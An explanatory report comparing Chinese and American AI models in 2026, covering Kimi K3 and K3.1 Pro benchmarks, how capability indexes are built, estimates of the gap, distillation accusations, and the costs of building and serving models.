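Like V3, K3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, so K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. The router has to spread the work evenly, or some chips will sit idle while others finish.

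Moonshot designed much of K3 itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, thanks to a new architecture and better training methods and data. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot uses its own technique for keeping track of earlier text. The other 24 use a version of DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, so Moonshot was following another Chinese company as well as the Americans.

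Moonshot compared K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three, which was a week old.

| Test | Subject | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSWE | Work on real software | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
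| APEX-Agents | Professional office tasks | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and noticeably less pleasant to use. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's full list, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the tests, and most covered vision or work as an agent, in which a model uses tools over many steps. None covered hacking or very long documents, and they included little advanced maths. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems.

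K3 did very well on at least one test that Moonshot could not have prepared for. AA-Briefcase is a private set of office tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files, and Artificial Analysis rates them with Elo scores, as in chess. K3 scored 1543, second only to Fable 5 with 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 816.

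### Three months later

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to carry out tasks. Moonshot applied reinforcement learning to hundreds of subjects at once and did not need to train a new base model. DeepSeek had similarly turned V3 into R1 at little extra cost.

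On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical computer tasks, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis later measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, the highest score of any model it tested.

Moonshot also deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

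At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three behind Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the frontier on this index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index, and K3.1 Pro's score dropped to 46, 12 points behind Opus 5.5, although neither model had changed.

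### Two ways to combine many tests

Artificial Analysis calculates a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current version, in four groups that each count for a quarter of the total: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The formula is simple:

index = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + w9 × s9

Each s is a model's score on one test, and each w is the weight Artificial Analysis gives that test. If a test has a weight of 10%, a model that scores 20 points higher on it gains two points on the index. The result therefore depends on which tests the company picks and how heavily it weights them.

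The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works differently. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and that each test has a difficulty. It borrows a method called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, meaning the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope, k, sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI uses all available results at once to find the values that best predict models' actual scores.

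Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, but one has a difficulty of 130 and the other 160. K3, with an ability of about 155.5, should score 93% on the easier test and 39% on the harder one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an ability of about 161, should score 96% and 52%. The two models score almost the same on the easier test, so it is a poor measure of the gap between them. The ECI accounts for this, while a weighted average treats a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one.

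The ECI has weaknesses too. As a single number, it doesn't distinguish a model that is good at everything from one that is very good at coding but mediocre at maths. The score is also uncertain when a model has taken few tests. The 90% confidence interval for K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2.

### Why K3 looked closer on one index than on the other

Converting scores into months is also imprecise, because scores jump from one model release to the next. A follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier American models. Counting back to the release of the stronger model gives the shortest plausible gap, and counting back to the weaker one gives the longest.

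On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, so scaling01 estimated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were much older, so the estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to many models gave a gap of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

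Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. At the time, agent tasks and short programming tasks, K3's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. For this reason, scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. Based on the usual relationship between the indexes, K3 should have scored about 158.3 on the ECI. It scored 2.8 points lower, a difference of about two and a half months of progress at Moonshot's average pace.

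The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Any predicted date for China overtaking America therefore depends heavily on one company's selection of tests.

### What the October revision changed

Artificial Analysis (2026) made its index harder. It added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of a real software project would accept a model's work, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. It also revised three other tests, mostly by removing easy or faulty questions, and dropped three others. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the tests.

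Four of the new or revised tests explain nearly all of K3.1 Pro's new distance from Opus 5.5.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (physics research) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

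Together they account for at least 11 of the 12 points, although they make up only half of the index. K3.1 Pro was about level with Opus 5.5 on the other half.

A simple explanation for all of these results is that K3.1 Pro is excellent at computer tasks and office work but much weaker at science and academic knowledge, which now count for more. Moonshot may also have trained its model to do well on the old tests, which would help explain why K3.1 Pro did poorly on the private FrontierCode. But that wouldn't explain all of the results, because the two tests with the largest contributions aren't private, and K3 had excelled at the private AA-Briefcase.

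The lead has grown since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 65 on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is 19 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, compared with a lead of three points in late October. Nine points of the increase come from the revision of the index and seven from Anthropic's progress within about a month.

### Estimates of the gap

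In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a second index, the Progress Index, to compare models over long periods on one scale. Raschka (2026) used it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to measure the time between a publicly available closed model reaching a score and an open-weight release matching it. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 95 and K3.1 Pro 64. K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released at the beginning of September.

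By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a stronger open-weight model. A gap measured on the day of a release is therefore the smallest it will be until the follower's next release. Raschka also counts from the publication of the weights, but customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service 12 days earlier, when it was 52 days behind.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at how long the tasks are that models can complete. It measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The gap follows from these two figures:

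lag = log2(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

The gap tends to be wider in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the model four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using a special version of Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material suggests that part of this lag may be deliberate.

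| Date | Model or group | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Chinese models | ECI | 7 | Epoch AI, cited by TIME |
| Average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
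| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tests | 4–7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 | Barry |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |

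Some rows cover Chinese models and others cover open-weight models from any country. The two groups overlap heavily because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese. On 3 December, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind the frontier.

Private tests generally show a wider gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, sometimes without meaning to. The private tests may also cover skills that open models lack.

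A backward-looking gap of three to five months in general ability is a fair summary of the 2026 estimates. The best Chinese models have at times been closer than that in practical office and computer work, but they are probably further behind in advanced maths and science. The gap seems to have narrowed from Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months.

### How long catching up would take

The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate, because which company is improving faster depends on the measure. The average gap since January, which Epoch AI puts at four months, corresponds to eight points on the ECI. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year by July, so it would have needed about seven months to gain them. Anthropic was gaining at least 18.1 points a year, so it would have pulled further ahead in the meantime.

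Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that the gap is narrowing. The length of tasks that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. Open models are 4.4 months behind, but at that rate they would need only about three months to reach the closed models' current level.

K3.1 Pro is an early test of these forecasts. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it. Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI, and K3.1 Pro has already passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If that index is accurate, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in about six and a half months, two months ahead of the forecast. But K3 also looked better on Artificial Analysis' main index than on the ECI, so Moonshot may be less than two months ahead of the forecast, or the forecast may still prove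 right.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, such as the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used before its announcement.

In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back because the law on releasing such powerful models was unclear. Fable 5.1 came out about six weeks later, and K3.1 Pro followed 52 days after that. If Fable 5.1 was ready in mid-July, the gap was more than three months. American companies also test their models' safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 estimated could hide another month of their lead.

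Chinese companies have unreleased models as well. Moonshot's engineers used an early version of K3 for much of their work before the public could try it. The gap between unreleased models is larger than the gap between public ones only if American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release a finished model. That is plausible, given American companies' safety testing and their reluctance to release models that are good at hacking, but no outsider can measure the delays.

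The public gap is the right measure for a customer choosing between products, but the private gap matters more in a race where AI speeds up research, because a company's researchers use its best model whether or not it is for sale.

### How distillation works

A company that can't see how a rival trained its model can still learn from what the model writes. In the original form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. This requires detailed access to the teacher, so a company usually does it with its own models. When people accuse a company of distilling a rival's model, they generally mean a simpler process:

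1. The company collects a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It has the teacher answer them, ideally with its reasoning.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by checking maths results or running code.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it would with any other text.

A student model learns more from a stronger model's full solution, which shows every step, than from a reward for a correct result, which a weak model may almost never receive on hard problems. A company can also use the stronger model to grade the student's answers, which transfers less information but may still help.

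DeepSeek provided some of the best evidence on how well this works by using R1 to teach Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results by model size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
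| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 in maths. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, far more than the table suggests. The smallest student still solved most of the easier problems in MATH, but did far worse on the AIME and the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

Guo and colleagues also tried training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, much as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. It reached 47% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model worked far better than learning by trial and error, but it required someone to build the stronger model first.

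### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic made further allegations in September, and US agencies have accused six companies.

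Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were about as long, Moonshot could have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, only about 1 billion. These amounts are tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but post-training needs much less text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so the alleged campaigns by MiniMax and Moonshot were large enough to make a real difference to them.

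Anthropic can see how customers use its service, so it is well placed to detect unusual patterns and count exchanges. It can't see what a rival does with the answers. The rival may have trained on some of them and used others to test its own models or do ordinary work. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has an interest in presenting their success as derived from other companies' work.

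### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach a similar level with several times less compute, which would make up for only part of this difference. If a company needed three times less compute, for instance, it could have a tenth of its rival's compute and compete as though it had three tenths.

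The evidence for "several times" is patchy. Judging by scores on the maths benchmark MATH, distilling R1 into Qwen saved a factor of a hundred or more in pretraining compute, but the saving was only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only one of the methods behind that. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. But the smaller models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

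K3.1 Pro shows a similar weakness in academic knowledge. This fits the idea that Moonshot relied on distillation, but it proves little, since R1 had the same weakness compared with o1. Extra reinforcement learning on coding and office tasks would also produce a model better at those tasks than at recalling facts.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. According to scaling01, distillation could be one reason. But it may also be easier to catch up than to lead, and Chinese companies may have focused on skills that the index rewards. The comparison also centers on Moonshot and Zhipu, the two Chinese companies that improved fastest. On the ECI, both were improving more slowly than Anthropic, which supports the explanation that they focused on skills the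 Artificial Analysis index rewards.

K3 is hard to explain as a copy. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to learn from it, and K3 still beat it on a third of Moonshot's tests. A model trained only to imitate another has no obvious way to do that. Moonshot also needed an efficient design for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and a system for reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks, and nobody can extract either from Claude's answers. Epoch AI likewise doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well in many different settings.

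Most likely, distillation saved Moonshot and others some time and compute in post-training, on top of strong research of their own. Companies have long caught up by taking apart rivals' products, as Huawei did early on with a telephone switch. But Huawei could keep the switch it had bought, whereas a company that distils Claude needs continued access to each new version. Anthropic and OpenAI can make distillation less effective by detecting suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning or selling their best models only to customers they trust. Chinese developers would then have to rely more on their own research and compute.

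## What Chinese models cost to build and to use

Chinese developers need money for research and compute, and they attract customers mainly with low prices. "Cost" can mean three things. The price is what a customer pays for a token. The serving cost is what the developer spends on chips, electricity and operations to produce that token. The development cost covers research, experiments and training, and a company pays most of it before it sells anything. A developer can sell tokens at a loss, and a model that is cheap to serve may have been expensive to develop.

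Developers usually charge per million tokens (about 750,000 words), and they charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for the text it reads. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives output prices for July 2026. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) gives the August price of Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model.

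| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Share of Fable 5's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | $4.40 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $10 | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 | 100% |

The largest cost differences are between models of different quality. Fable 5 cost 57 times as much as V4-Pro, but it was also much better. K3 came closer to Fable 5 in quality and cost 30% as much, which was still more than Sonnet 5.

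DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price and introduced separate peak and off-peak rates a few days after releasing an improved version in mid-August. The output price rose from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan during Beijing office hours and 13.5 yuan at other times, or roughly $4 and $2, according to 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026). The new peak price was slightly higher than the price before the 75% cut that DeepSeek had announced as permanent in May.

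On 7 December the August version cost $4.40 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies sell access to models, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter input prices for V4 Flash 0731 and V4 Pro* (2026). That is five times V4-Pro's July price, but less than a tenth of Fable 5's July price.

### What a finished task costs

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as on the price per token. In an example with invented token counts, Fable 5 writes 100,000 tokens to complete a task and K3 writes 250,000. At July prices, the task costs $5 with Fable 5 and $3.75 with K3, so K3 saves only 25% even though its price per token is 70% lower. If K3 needed more than about 333,000 tokens, it would be the more expensive choice.

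Failures can matter even more, as Yao argued with his example of the engineer who has ten tasks a day:

cost per finished task = cost of tokens + (1 − success rate) × cost of fixing a failure

Suppose Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time and each failure takes $50 worth of work to fix. A finished task then costs $10 on average, $5 for the model and $5 for fixing failures. K3 costs $3.75 per attempt, so it has to succeed at least 87.5% of the time to be as cheap. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, a finished task costs $13.75. On simple work that both models nearly always get right, customers keep the whole saving from K3's lower price.

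Agents also read far more than they write, because they usually reread the same long text at every step. DeepSeek charges little for text it has already processed and stored, but this price rose twelvefold at peak times, from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan per million tokens. An agent that reads 5 million stored tokens and writes 250,000 new ones used to cost about 1.6 yuan, and now costs about 8.3 yuan ($1.20) at peak times.

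Companies have also saved money by using Chinese models, though less than the price lists suggest. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase, wrote in June that it had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM models. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for its simpler coding tasks. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for around 70% of his daily work.

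On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in the month to late August were Chinese. But Chinese models accounted for the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of tasks. Customers seem to send Chinese models a lot of routine work and pay American companies for harder work. OpenRouter is an imperfect sample because most Claude users probably don't use it through a marketplace.

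### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from model design. In a mixture of experts, the computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. K3 activates less than 4% of its parameters for each token. UBS estimates that some Chinese models activate up to about 10%, while some American ones activate 15–30% (Li 2026, *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*). A model that activates 5% of its parameters needs about a quarter as much computation per token as an equally large model that activates 20%.

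The real saving is smaller, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory, and a model that uses fewer parameters at a time generally needs more in total to be equally good. American companies keep these numbers secret, so the UBS estimates for them are guesses. Those companies can use the method too, since Google researchers were already using it in language models in 2017.

DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention compresses the model's memory of earlier text, which saves the most space on long texts. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 in a standard design with the same attention heads. Over V3's 61 layers, with two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400, so a chip can serve many more customers at once. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because most developers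 had already found other ways to shrink this memory. DeepSeek has published the technique, so American rivals can use it too, as Moonshot did.

Good scheduling also lowers costs. UBS estimates that leading Chinese companies keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time, compared with 40–50% for the industry. If the chips cost the same per hour, this makes each token about 29–43% cheaper. Competitors with good engineers can match this too, given some time.

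Salaries are harder to match but matter much less. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. If a company with 1,000 researchers saved $200,000 on each, it would save $200 million a year, which is about what Anthropic is spending on compute every two days.

Electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has built many power stations and transmission lines. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Even halving the bill saves relatively little. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 13 cents an hour, while DeepSeek put the rental price of a chip at $2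 an hour. Halving the power price would lower the total by about 3%, and Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. China probably benefits more from being able to connect new data centres to the grid faster.

Chinese chips could save far more. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese AI company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. At that ratio, even chips with half the performance would provide five times as much computing power for the money. But Huawei can't make enough chips, so few developers can take full advantage of the lower price.

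Competition also pushes Chinese developers to accept thin margins. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026). UBS estimates that Chinese companies keep 20–40% of what they charge for model access after paying to serve the models. If some tokens cost $1 to serve, a company with a 30% margin charges $1.43 for them and one with a 60% margin charges $2.50. American companies can lower their margins too, but they would have less money for research.

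Open weights push prices down further, because any company with suitable chips can sell the same model. In October, 19 companies offered the April version of V4-Pro, and Baidu charged $0.34 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Unless Baidu was selling at a loss, DeepSeek's old price of $0.87 was well above the serving cost, so DeepSeek was probably not losing money on each token, before counting research costs.

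The lowest output price for the August version was $1.48, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The two versions presumably cost about the same to run, so the higher price is probably due to strong demand and a shortage of chips.

The largest savings seem to come from engineering and thin margins, both of which rivals can copy. Chinese solar companies had a more durable advantage, because nobody else could quickly build factories and supplier networks on the same scale.

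### American companies lower their prices

In August, OpenAI said it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. Liu attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. That is plausible, but competition among American companies and their falling serving costs could also explain them.

Price reductions, through new model versions and discounts for large customers, lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the documents for its planned stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. The reductions came to less than 4% of third-quarter revenue, so Chinese competition had done little damage to Anthropic's revenue by September.

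Prices were therefore moving closer together. OpenAI cut prices on some of its models in the same month that DeepSeek raised its prices. DeepSeek's main problem was that it had too little compute to meet demand.

### The shortage of compute

Peak pricing makes sense for a company whose chips are fully used during the day and partly idle at night. People in the Chinese industry saw DeepSeek's new prices as a response to tight compute and pressure to earn money, according to *DeepSeek-V4系列正式商用，峰谷分级定价今日生效、高峰时段价格翻倍* (钟, 2026). UBS also considers computing capacity the main constraint on Chinese developers. If a price cut raises demand, the developer needs more chips to earn anything from that demand.

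In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and its spending has grown much further since. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

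Anthropic is short of chips too, but it can pay to get more. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute on long-term contracts. This was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion over the next two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

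MiniMax and Zhipu are small companies, and China's internet giants can afford much more. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, and it has since said that it may spend more. That averages less than $18 billion a year, while Anthropic currently spends almost $40 billion a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Alibaba buys chips and buildings that last for years while Anthropic mostly rents, and because Alibaba serves many customers besides its own AI researchers. Export controls also sometimes prevent Chinese companies from buying good chips that they could afford.

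### Can clever methods make up for it?

Epoch AI points out that a new method closes the gap only if the company with less compute gains more from it than its rival does. If an algorithm makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold advantage in compute is still tenfold.

A shortage of chips may encourage invention, because it gives a company a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. A leader may prefer a tested method, since a failed training run costs it many times more. DeepSeek's researchers have shown with Multi-head Latent Attention and GRPO that they are good at finding ideas that save compute.

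But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. At the companies Epoch AI looked at, experiments account for most of the spending on compute. Some methods work properly only on a large scale, so a company that can afford only small tests might discard them. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a mixture of experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. Epoch AI adds that companies with a lot of compute, mainly Google and OpenAI, developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning model.

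Copying other companies' ideas saves research work, but American companies can copy DeepSeek's just as easily. Researchers also move both ways between companies with more compute and companies with less. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving.

The best evidence that copying can't replace research is that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. Similarly, the imitators in Mansfield's survey still had to spend about two-thirds of what the inventor had spent.

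In April 2026, three months before K3, Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it called its evidence limited. Gordon reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who hadn't expected such a strong Chinese model for at least another six months. Moonshot therefore did better than at least some informed people thought its compute allowed. But K3 was still four to five months behind on Epoch AI's own index, so it didn't refute the argument.

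### What Anthropic's figures mean for followers

Anthropic revealed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, shared the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to a similar publication by OpenAI. He attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that it covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

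A training run of this size is within reach of a large Chinese company. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations is about 30 times as large as V3's. At V3's efficiency, it would take roughly 85 million H800 chip-hours and cost $170 million at $2 an hour. A company with 50,000 of these chips could finish it in about ten weeks.

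Kaplan's data also suggest that companies that can't afford ever larger base models can still improve their models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anthropic achieved the gains mainly through reinforcement learning, as Moonshot later did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

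The same figures can be bad news for followers. If Anthropic needs so little compute for a final run, most of its spending must go elsewhere. The $170 million in the example is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Anthropic can also run a huge number of experiments to find better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a company without Anthropic's methods would need more than 10^26 operations to train an equally good model.

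Which reading is right depends on how quickly the methods spread. A follower pays only for its own training run if it already knows the methods. Otherwise, it must also pay for experiments to find them. Competitors took months to work out the method behind o1, even though it turned out to be simple. Dozens of small improvements to data and training would be harder to guess from the outside, because no single announcement reveals which of them matter.

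### More customers or more research

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of compute slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as many equally good researchers. If instead its methods made each chip do three times as much useful research, it would reach 58% of its rival's speed. The formula's exponents are assumptions, and it leaves out anything a follower learns from the leader. But it suggests that lower salaries can't make up for the missing compute, since a company that pays half as much can hire only twice as many people on the same budget.

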